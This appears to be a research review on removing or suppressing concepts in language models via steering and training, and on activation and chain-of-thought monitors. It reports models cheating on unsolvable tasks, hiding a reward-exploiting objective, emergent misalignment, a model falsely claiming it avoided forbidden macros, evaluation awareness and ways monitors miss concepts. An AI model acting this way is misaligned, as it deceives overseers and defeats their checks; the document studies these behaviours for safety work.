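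The edited model still wrote fluently. Even under the heavy edit, it did about as well as before at classifying the sentiment of a text, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. It also became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. It did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

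The edited model also used flatter, more mechanical language when asked to narrate its stream of consciousness or describe the experience of someone opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years. The stories it wrote were only slightly worse, so the edit had not caused a general loss of writing ability.

Removing one concept should impair a model much less than removing the ten strongest at every token. But the damage depends on what the model was using the concept for, and even an unwanted concept can be useful. Claude became worse at avoiding France when it lost its early representation of France, and a model without the concept "fake" might be worse at recognising a scam.

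An imprecise concept vector adds to the damage because it can also carry the topic or writing style of the examples used to make it, and adding the vector then adds these too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) presents a way to clean the vector by keeping the directions along which the target concept varies and suppressing those it shares with other concepts. This method beat the other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four types of task. Over several turns of conversation, it matched a system prompt (a developer's standing instruction), while other steering methods drifted. Subtracting an uncleaned vector would also remove the unrelated material, so the same cleaning might make removal safer.

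### Steering compared with prompting

For anyone who just wants to keep a concept out of a model's answers, the obvious alternative is to ask. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that compares the two approaches, mostly by testing whether a method can get a model to write about a concept. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the user's request and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

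score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A method therefore can't score well by producing nonsense full of the concept.

To measure suppression, Wu and colleagues replaced the benchmark's concept rating with 2 minus that rating. They rewrote the users' requests to invite the concept, then tried to keep it out either with a system prompt or by subtracting a steering vector. In a separate test with 20 rules about the form of an answer, the user told the model to disregard the system prompt. The table shows the score of the best steering vector in each case, and of a system prompt placed before the user's message.

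| Model | Request invites the concept: prompt | Request invites the concept: vector | User overrides the prompt: prompt | User overrides the prompt: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.40 | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The prompt did better than the steering vector in all four models when the user merely invited the concept. The vector did better when the user tried to override the prompt, most clearly in the three larger models. Larger models are better at following instructions, including a user's instruction to ignore earlier ones. A steering vector isn't part of the conversation, so the user can't contradict it.

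But the vector's advantage depends on the layer where researchers apply it. In the two smaller models, they tried two layers, and at the later one the vector did worse than the prompt even under attack. The advantage also depends on the type of attack. Another attack fills the prompt with examples of answers that break the rule. Against it, the vector in Gemma 3 12B did much better than a system prompt at the start of the conversation but only about as well as one placed after the user's message. With the system prompt there, however, the model is prone to reveal its contents.

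More recent benchmarks mostly test whether steering can add a concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using up to 500 concepts. It measured how well each method expressed the concept and how it affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and safety. No activation steering method expressed the concepts better than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects. Stronger steering generally increased both concept expression and side effects. In languages other than English, the methods usually still expressed the concept, but the side effects tended to be worse.

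Better methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. Sparse autoencoders did badly on the original benchmark, where their highest score on Gemma 2 9B was 0.19, compared with about 1.07 for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen show that poorly chosen features caused much of this shortfall. When they used features they had matched to labelled texts, the autoencoders came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but still didn't match prompting.

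Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) suggest in *Steer Like the LLM* that the gap arises because a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern most steering methods don't follow. They trained a method to set the steering strength at each token as a prompt would, and it compared well with prompting on AxBench. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, one version of this method expressed concepts very strongly in Gemma 2 9B but had more side effects than prompting.

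Suppressing a concept might be harder than promoting one. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) compares turning down unhelpful units in Llama 2 7B's activations with turning up helpful ones. On a test of everyday cause and effect, turning down the unhelpful units raised accuracy from 70.8% to 71.6%, while turning up the helpful ones raised it to 82.8%. On another test, the two methods did almost equally well. This evidence is indirect because the units affect how well the model does a task and may not represent a concept that anyone wants to remove.

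All these benchmarks score the model's answers without measuring its activations after steering. A steering vector that keeps goblins out of every answer gets the maximum suppression score even if the model still represents goblins along other directions.

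## Can training remove an unwanted internal state?

Training can make a state such as frustration much rarer in a model, and can stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait while it learns something else. There is less evidence that training can remove a concept or trait the model already has. Unwanted behaviour often returns with further training, apparently through different internal features, and knowledge that a model seems to have lost can come back quickly.

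Most training methods score only what the model writes, so they might weaken a concept inside the model or just teach the model to keep the concept out of its text. Other methods act on the activations during training, which is more direct but doesn't guarantee that the concept goes away.

### Training a model not to sound distressed

Gemma 3 27B often sounds distraught when users keep rejecting its answers. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tested models on impossible number puzzles and other questions, repeatedly telling them that their answers were wrong. Another language model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, more than 70% of Gemma's replies scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

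Reassuring prompts that asked Gemma to stay calm helped only partly. They lowered its average score from 4.3 to 2 in three-turn conversations, but 10.5% of its replies still scored at least 5. Fine-tuning Gemma on 650 calm replies didn't help, and one version was slightly worse.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) worked much better. It trains the model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Soligo and colleagues used only 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated reply to a number puzzle. The share of high-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, including on questions unrelated to puzzles. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning.

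Since DPO used only text, it could have taught Gemma to hide its frustration. Two results suggest that it did more. First, training only the layers from 40 onwards did little, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all 62. If the model had only learned to block emotional words just before writing them, training the late layers should have been enough. Second, a measure based on word scores showed less emotion in the middle layers after training, even on highly frustrated text. However, this measure could miss a form of frustration that doesn't make emotional words more likely.

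Gemma still had the concept of frustration after DPO, since it did as well as before on a test of emotional understanding. It could also still become frustrated. When the researchers started its reply with a very frustrated passage, 38% of its continuations scored at least 5, about the same as for the base model. DPO made Gemma much less likely to become frustrated, but did not reliably help it recover.

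### The risk of concealment

An emotion concept can influence a model even when its reply is calm. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 171 emotions from stories about characters who felt them. They steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with some of these vectors while it worked on programming tasks that had no honest solution. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector at the greatest strength, and about 70% when they added it at the same strength. In one case where adding the vector led the model to cheat, its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation.

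Sofroniew and colleagues therefore warn against penalising a model for expressing negative emotions. The training might leave the emotion concepts in place and teach the model to conceal them, and this habit could spread to other kinds of dishonesty. They didn't test this prediction by training a model this way. The Gemma results are some evidence against it, but Soligo and colleagues point out that a more capable model might be better at hiding its states.

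Ordinary training changes how active emotion concepts are inside a model, but not very selectively. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that made it an assistant, using the activations just before each reply. Vectors for emotions such as "gloomy" and "brooding" became more active, and those for "playful", "spiteful" and "enthusiastic" became less active. The changes were similar for emotionally charged and neutral prompts (correlation 0.90). This comparison assumes that the vectors mean the same thing in both versions of the model.

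Training can also affect whether a model reports what is happening inside it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes training five models with DPO to say that they have thoughts and internal states instead of denying it. Four of them became better at detecting concepts injected into their activations. All five improved when trained to claim only a functional counterpart of such states. The paper concludes that learning to deny internal states suppresses real detection. If so, a model's denial that it is thinking about something is poor evidence that training has removed the thought.

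### Counterfactual reflection training

Training a model on what it says can also add wanted concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces counterfactual reflection training, which is based on the idea that a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say. If that is right, changing what a model would say when asked to reflect should change how it behaves even when it isn't asked.

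The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as follows:

1. They took 10,000 tasks from the environments Anthropic uses for training, had the model start each one, and stopped it at a random turn. In some cases it had already done something wrong, and in others it was only in a position to.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the original model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection of two to four paragraphs on the task.
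4. They deleted the principles from the prompt and fine-tuned the model to produce the reflection. The training scored only the reflection and not the model's work on the task.

Two later tests did not interrupt the model. In the first, the model takes over from an agent that failed to find a software bug and invented one by editing the code. The model then has to write a progress report. This test uses 27 such cases with five reports each, and a score of 1 means the report presents the invented bug as real. In the second test, the model plays a professional with secret instructions to deceive, such as a medical consultant told to promote traditional remedies over evidence-based medicine. This test has 100 scenarios with five answers each.

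| Test | Score before training | Score after training | What mostly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | More reports openly admitted the fabrication |
| Deceptive roles | 0.38 | 0.05 | More answers refused the secret instructions and disclosed them |

After training, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more prominently at the end of the test prompt. Removing such words from the model's internal state undid most of the improvement in the first test but much less of it in the second. The same edit did not change the untrained model's score in the first test.

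The first test is good evidence that the added concepts influenced the model's behaviour. A control that removed other words equally active in the trained model would make the evidence even stronger, because the same edit probably removes less from a model in which ethics words are rare.

Another possible, simpler explanation for the improvement is that training on ten thousand reflections about acting honestly makes a model more honest in general, however it reasons. To test this, researchers could train another copy on the same reflections but attach each one to an unrelated task. If the copy improved just as much, the link between a situation and what the model would say about it would matter less than Gurnee and colleagues suggest.

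This method fills the J-space with wanted concepts instead of forbidding unwanted ones, which avoids the problem of naming the concept to be suppressed. It somewhat resembles giving people a red Volkswagen to think about instead. But the researchers looked for words that had become more active, so their results don't show whether deception-related concepts became weaker. The model may still have represented the option of lying but been less likely to choose it.

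### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Other methods are meant to prevent a trait from developing. Researchers usually test them on emergent misalignment, in which a model learns a narrow bad habit and then behaves badly in general. In the original experiments (Betley et al., 2025), models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code also praised dictators and recommended crimes.

In preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers add a persona vector (a concept vector for a character trait) for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, as described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Suppose an activation normally extends 1 unit along the direction for malice, and the training examples would be easiest to imitate at 5 units. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the weights to supply the missing 4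 units, which remain after training. If the researchers supply those 4 units themselves, the weights don't need to change in that direction. The activation then returns to 1 when they stop adding the vector after training.

Real training is much messier, but the example also suggests why steering in the opposite direction could backfire. If the researchers subtracted 4 units during training, the weights would have to add 8 units to reach 5, and the activation would rise to 9 once the subtraction stopped.

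Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Drake and Eberstadt found a similar result in a model with 7 billion parameters. Steering away from the misalignment direction during fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same size lowered it. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Their explanation is that training compensated for the subtraction. The effect comes from how the weights adapt, so although it resembles a rebound, it doesn't require the model to monitor itself for an unwanted thought.

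Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea through text. During training, the prompt asks for the bad behaviour, so the model can produce it without becoming generally worse. Nadaf found that the first training step pushed the model less towards broad misalignment with such a prompt than with a scrambled prompt of the same length, but did not test the finished model.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that preventative steering and inoculation prompting also make it harder for a model to learn the narrow task. This may not matter when the task is giving bad advice, but it would matter if a useful skill depended on the same direction.

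### Removing the concept during training

Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Researchers first identify directions in the model's activations for the concepts they don't want it to use. They then project these directions out throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. Casademunt and colleagues reported about a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers, with no loss of performance on the training task.

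Nadaf ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, with a less encouraging result. He gave the model identical replies after describing the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. He extracted the main directions of this difference before any harmful fine-tuning, and then removed them in several ways.

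| What Nadaf removed the directions from | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% of answers misaligned | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with random directions removed |
| Weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% without removal |
| Activations of the finished model | 36% less misalignment | 1.6% more with random directions removed |

In the first row, the misaligned answers disappeared on all 83 groups of test prompts. But the random directions probably carried less of the activations' normal content, so comparing against them doesn't fully rule out general disruption as the cause. The second row shows that stopping the weights from changing along the targeted directions isn't enough, perhaps because the model can still use those directions in its activations. The third row suggests that the targeted directions matter more for acquiring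 the trait than for expressing it later.

However, the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Its score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf points out that the two results aren't independent, because both depend on the same ratings of how harmful an answer is. Removing the directions may have stopped the bad habit from spreading, or stopped the model from playing a reckless adviser at all. A model fine-tuned on harmless data learned its task with the directions removed, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, since harmless answers score well on the same ratings.

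Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, kept more of the narrow task by using a gentler method. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after harmful fine-tuning and looked for sparse autoencoder features that had changed. They kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model again, with an added penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than it did in a frozen copy. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is:

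penalty = max(0, feature in the trained model − feature in the frozen copy)²

If the feature's value is 3 in the trained model and 1 in the copy, the penalty is 4. If the value is 0.5 in the trained model, there is no penalty. The model can therefore keep using the feature as much as it did before, whereas projection removes the whole direction.

Averaged over six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. Performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random features had little or no benefit. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method also gave a better trade-off between preventing misalignment and learning the task than preventative steering, inoculation prompting, steering the finished model, or a penalty on any change in the model's output probabilities.

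### Why the behaviour comes back

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training beyond one pass through the data, misaligned behaviour gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They considered three explanations. The 20 features might have changed their meaning, later layers might have learned to work around the penalty, or the model might have started to use other features at the same layer or an earlier one.

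The last explanation has the most support. The behaviour still returned when the researchers froze every layer after the penalised one, so its return didn't require changes to those layers. The misalignment disappeared when they replaced the retrained model's activations at the penalised layer with the original model's while it wrote its answers. They also found new features at that layer that could control the behaviour, and penalising these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower.

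This shows how hard it is to remove a concept by penalising a fixed list of features. As long as the training data rewards a behaviour, the model can learn another way to produce it. The pressure in this experiment was unusually strong because every training example showed the model giving harmful advice or writing insecure code. If a developer trained on useful data with only a few bad examples, the behaviour might return more slowly or not at all.

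The simplest remedy may be to stop training earlier. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models usually master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. Stopping then prevented the misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90% of the task performance.

These results also depend on emergent misalignment being a good test case, which is doubtful. The same paper found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that superficial features of the training data strongly affect both misalignment and its reversal. Models seemed to recover quickly when fine-tuned on good answers, but most of this effect disappeared after the researchers controlled for answer length.

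Blocking one direction may work less well when fine-tuning can change the whole model than when it uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA concentrated the weight changes along the misalignment direction at 3.7 times the rate expected by chance. When all the weights were trained, the concentration was close to that for secure code. This evidence is indirect, because the size of the weight change along a direction doesn't show how much the behaviour depends on it.

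### Gone or only unexpressed?

Nadaf also tried to remove misalignment by editing a model's weights after training. In one test, he edited the weights to clear the misalignment directions, then added those directions back to the activations at increasing strength. The model became misaligned at the same strength as before the edit, whereas it should have needed a stronger push if the edit had removed the trait. When he extracted the directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what he found lay inside the space the edit was meant to clear.

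Two other weight edits also failed. One subtracted the part of the weight change that lay along the misalignment directions, but this was only 0.3% of the total change. All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weight changes, and a better method might work.

Researchers face the same problem with unlearning, where they train a model to lose specific knowledge, such as copyrighted text or dangerous technical information. If the model then answers questions on the subject no better than chance, it may have lost the knowledge or only learned not to use it.

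Relearning tests can help show whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model or only hid it. After unlearning, researchers fine-tune the model on a few of the facts it was supposed to lose, then test it on others that can't be worked out from those. If the knowledge is gone, learning the first facts shouldn't restore the others. In 2024, Deeb and Roger found that this kind of fine-tuning recovered 88% of the original accuracy with the unlearning methods they tested, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights. Unlearning can still be useful against people who can only send prompts, but it offers much less protection against someone who can retrain the model.

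Unwanted behaviour can return in a similar way. One method for preventing emergent misalignment penalises the model for moving away from its original outputs. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* describes this protection as fragile, because misalignment spreads again after a little training without the penalty.

A relearning test would also help clarify what DPO did to Gemma. Researchers could fine-tune the calm version on a few frustrated replies to number puzzles and measure how quickly frustration returned on other subjects. They would need to run the same test on a model that had never shown much frustration, because any model can learn to sound distressed. If Gemma relearned the habit much faster than the other model, DPO had probably left much of the original tendency in place.

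## What does this mean for monitors that read activations?

Relearning tests need a new training run for every question, whereas a monitor that reads activations can check a model while people are using it. Such monitors have found signs of hidden goals and evaluation awareness that didn't appear in the models' text. But a monitor can fire because someone told the model to avoid a concept, or fail to fire when the concept still affects behaviour. For now, these monitors are most useful for deciding what to investigate.

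### Two models with known faults

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports tests of the Jacobian lens on two models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the first by training a model on invented documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then rewarding it for passing real programming tasks. It learned to cheat often and began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained it to. Later safety training made it behave well in ordinary chat, but not in longer programming work.

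Gurnee and colleagues compared a baseline model with versions saved after each of these three stages. They gave all four the same 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" reached the lens's top ten at the start of the reply. For a request to write a program that checks credit card numbers, the lens showed "code", "request" and "prompt" in the baseline, and "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the other versions.

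The baseline showed almost no such words on any of the prompts. In the other versions, the signal was strongest when the researchers made the reply begin with "I", and weaker when they averaged over the first 20 tokens the model wrote itself. It didn't appear on prompts unrelated to coding.

The baseline saw the same prompts, so the difference must come from training. But it's less clear that the words represent an intention to deceive. They were already common after the model was trained on the invented documents, before it was rewarded for cheating, so they may partly reflect what those documents were about. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* also suggests that this kind of broad misalignment is fairly easy to detect.

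The second model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned to exploit a reward model's errors, and it hid this objective from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a baseline model without the objective, and the logit lens found neither in the misaligned model. The review rates this result more highly, but warns that such training may keep a model focused on the subject it was trained on. A fault that arose by accident might leave a weaker trace.

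Natural language autoencoders also helped audit this model. Anthropic's automated auditor, which had no access to the training data, found the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, points out that an auditor who can search the pretraining texts finds the planted documents easily. This limits what the result shows, but a real fault may not come from any single document that a search could find.

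### Measuring evaluation awareness

With a normal model, researchers have no planted fault to check a monitor against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they measured evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and generated a description of the activation at each token. Another language model judged whether each description showed awareness of being tested. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its descriptions did. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

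Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model was aware of being evaluated on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was under 1% in ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

For SWE-bench, a fairer comparison is ordinary programming work. The monitor flagged two of 50 transcripts, or 4%, from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, but the 26% for SWE-bench is well above that range.

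The counting rule also affects these numbers. If each description independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a transcript with 50 descriptions would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. The percentages are therefore better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often the model believes it is being tested, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge.

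They also checked whether the measure changed when it should. Adding an evaluation-awareness vector to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more like real use did not raise it on any of 11 evaluations, though several of the decreases were small enough to be due to chance. One rewrite turned a chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound.

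Gurnee and colleagues then compared the autoencoder with a simple J-lens score, which measures how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appear relative to 100 unrelated words. The autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts. A flagged position had a higher J-lens score than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. The two tools agree fairly well, but they could share some errors.

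The monitors may also detect something other than evaluation awareness. For example, a description of the text as "consistent with swebench task format" counted as aware, but a model could recognise a familiar kind of problem without concluding that it is being tested. Finding out whether this recognition affects the model's behaviour requires an intervention, such as removing evaluation awareness in the blackmail test.

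### When an instruction sets off a monitor

In one audit of Opus 4.6, a tool returned a wrong result and the model silently replaced it with the correct one. The word "secret" appeared on the J-lens just after the wrong result. But "hiding" had appeared before the tool returned anything, when the model had nothing to hide. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this earlier reading to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

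Prohibitions could cause the same problem on a larger scale, because a developer might write "Never deceive the user" in the instructions for every conversation. In Claude, a forbidden concept appears on the lens about as often as one the prompt only mentions, so a monitor for deception could flag an honest model because its instructions forbid deception.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations, 100 involve real deception and 10,000 others contain a prohibition on deception.

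| Type of conversation | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real deception | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Prohibition, no deception | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 |
| All others | 89,900 | 1% | 899 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 3,989 |

Only 90 of the 3,989 flags, or 2.3%, are real cases of deception. A reviewer would read about 44 flagged conversations to find each one, even though the monitor catches 90% of real deception. If conversations with prohibitions set off the monitor no more often than other conversations, there would be 1,089 flags, or about 12 for each real case. Most flags would still be false because real deception is so rare in this example.

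How often a monitor raises a false alarm when a model is told not to think about a concept probably depends on the model and the monitor. In the 25-model benchmark by Kowalski and colleagues, monitors fired far more often when models were told to think about a concept than when they were told not to. These false alarms may therefore be less common in open models than the results for Claude suggest.

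Researchers could measure the false-alarm rate by giving a model the same honest tasks with no mention of deception, with a passing mention, with a statement that deception is irrelevant, and with a prohibition. Comparing the prohibition with no mention would show how many false alarms the prohibition adds, and the passing mention would show how many of those come from the word alone. Researchers would also need cases where the model does deceive someone under the same prohibition. If the monitor's scores for honest and deceptive cases overlap heavily, changing its threshold won't fix the problem.

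A developer could also compare each conversation with others that have the same system prompt, to cancel out the effect of the instructions. But this would cancel out any fault that affects every conversation. For example, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" for every type of prompt in the model with the hidden objective. Detecting that required a comparison with another model.

A monitor that ignores concepts the prompt forbids could miss cases where the model does what it was told not to do, which an auditor needs to know about. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

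Flags can have innocent causes other than prohibitions. Both Claude Code transcripts flagged for evaluation awareness were conversations about designing evaluations. "Fictional", one of the two words in the J-lens score, also tends to appear when Claude is playing a character. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the lens showed "dangerous" and "WARNING", apparently because the model had recognised an overdose.

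A model can behave well even after a highly alarming reading. In the blackmail test, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" just before Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, yet the unedited model never attempted blackmail. The lens can't distinguish a model that plans to threaten someone from one that has noticed the opportunity and will refuse. According to the review, many false positives are likely for reasons like this, and the lens should be used to suggest explanations that other methods can then test.

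### What a quiet monitor can mean

If a monitor doesn't fire, the concept may be absent. But the model may also represent the concept in a form the monitor doesn't detect, or handle it through automatic processing outside the J-space.

A monitor can miss a concept just because of the layer it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders at two layers of the model with the hidden objective. The earlier autoencoder, just before the middle, produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias. The later one, two thirds of the way through, often mentioned particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

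Different tools can also give conflicting readings of the same activations. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered a distressed English message in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions presented the user as Russian from the start of the message, but an auditor using the J-lens found no Russian-related words in the early part. The autoencoder was probably right, because the researchers later found faulty training data that paired English translations of foreign-language prompts with replies in the original language.

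A prohibition may also change the form a concept takes in the activations. A monitor built from ordinary text about bread might not detect the model's representation of the instruction "avoid bread". The benchmark's low detection rate under prohibition doesn't show whether this is happening.

Monitors that read the J-space may miss automatic processing. Gurnee and colleagues inserted a French sentence into a Spanish passage and asked the model whether the language changed partway through. The model still answered yes after they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space, so its answer didn't depend on the word the lens showed. They suggest that a harmful behaviour could become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it enough, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

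Autoencoders may have a similar limit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a model might represent some information in a way it can't put into words. They give the example of a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The model may respond to the trigger without being able to describe it.

A monitor can also miss a concept by reading the wrong tokens. In the blackmail evaluation, the autoencoder detected less evaluation awareness than the model had expressed in its written replies. The 50 sampled tokens came from replies thousands of tokens long. Even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it, so reading every token would help only partly, and it would take far more compute.

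Planting known cases is one way to test how much evidence a quiet monitor provides. The experiments that added an evaluation-awareness vector did this, and the monitor responded as it should have. In the invented example above, the monitor stays quiet in 96,011 conversations, including 10 of the 100 that involve deception. A quiet reading would lower the chance of deception from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,600. This calculation assumes that the monitor catches 90% of real cases, a rate that tests on planted cases may overestimate if real deception looks different inside the model.

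### Should developers train models to introspect?

A model that could report its own states accurately might reveal things that monitors miss. The experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggest that training can improve such reports.

Some researchers worry that training a model to know its own states better might also make it better at controlling them, which would make activation monitors less reliable. The little evidence available doesn't show this. Thompson and colleagues' training didn't significantly change the gap between "think" and "don't think" in Gemma. But they tested only one model and one kind of training, so it would be sensible to measure activation control before and after any similar training.

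Better introspection wouldn't replace monitors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for not just asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested. The question lets the model reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed earlier, and the answer is useful only if the model is honest.

### Should developers train on monitor readings?

Developers could use a monitor's readings of a model's internal states to train the model, for example by penalising it whenever it represents an intention to deceive.

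*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* argues against rewarding a model for activations with harmless descriptions. It cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Training an autoencoder leaves the model it describes unchanged, so that model can't adapt to it. But if a developer rewarded the model for harmless descriptions, the descriptions could improve without the model becoming any safer, and the monitor would then be least trustworthy on the concept it was supposed to check.

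Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment partly supports both sides. Their penalty on internal features worked at first, but a monitor limited to those features would have become unreliable once the bad behaviour returned through other features.

Developers could preserve an independent check by keeping a second monitor out of training, but only if it relied on sufficiently different information from the one used in training. Its readings would also become less informative if developers repeatedly used them to choose between versions of a model, since that is a slower form of optimisation.

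Counterfactual reflection training does not use monitor readings as a reward, but it can still affect what the lens shows. Training a model to write about honesty may make "honest" more prominent on the lens even if the model does not act more honestly. The evidence that the model did act more honestly comes from separate tests of its behaviour.

### Control over written reasoning

Developers also monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, tests how well models can change this reasoning on request. The researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, made by combining problems from existing benchmarks with instructions such as avoiding certain keywords, using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence.

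Frontier models followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their reasoning texts. They often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. This is clearer evidence that a model noticed its own failure than the "damn" and "fail" readings on the J-lens, because here the researchers could see the failure in the text.

Larger models did somewhat better, but models did worse when they reasoned for longer. In one version of Olmo 3 7B, the score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. But in the Olmo models that Kowalski and colleagues tested, control over activations changed little during training after pre-training. The scores measure different things, so progress on one may be weak evidence of progress on the other.

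In the copying experiments, most open models returned a forbidden concept's activation to about its usual level, but in the keyword experiments, frontier models rarely followed instructions about their written reasoning. One likely reason for the difference is that the forbidden keywords were relevant to the problem, while bread has nothing to do with copying a sentence about a bus. Leaving out a concept may be much easier when the model doesn't need it.

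If so, the copying experiments may underestimate how visible a concept remains when a model is using it to plan. Researchers could test this by telling the model not to think about spiders, asking it how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and checking whether "spider" still appears on the J-lens when it answers correctly.

OpenAI considers the low scores reassuring, because a model that can't reshape its reasoning on request probably can't do so to mislead a monitor. But following a user's instruction is only a stand-in for trying to mislead a monitor, and telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly. OpenAI doesn't know why the scores are low or whether they will stay low, so it planned to report them for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It has committed not to train its frontier models directly on the content of their chains of thought, for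 much the same reason that critics oppose training on activation readings.

Written reasoning is currently easier to monitor than activations because people can read it directly and models need it for hard problems. A model can complete only a limited number of steps in a single pass through its layers, so it must write down intermediate results to go further. According to the review of the J-lens, this advantage will probably shrink as larger models do more in each pass, and activation monitors are a useful backup.
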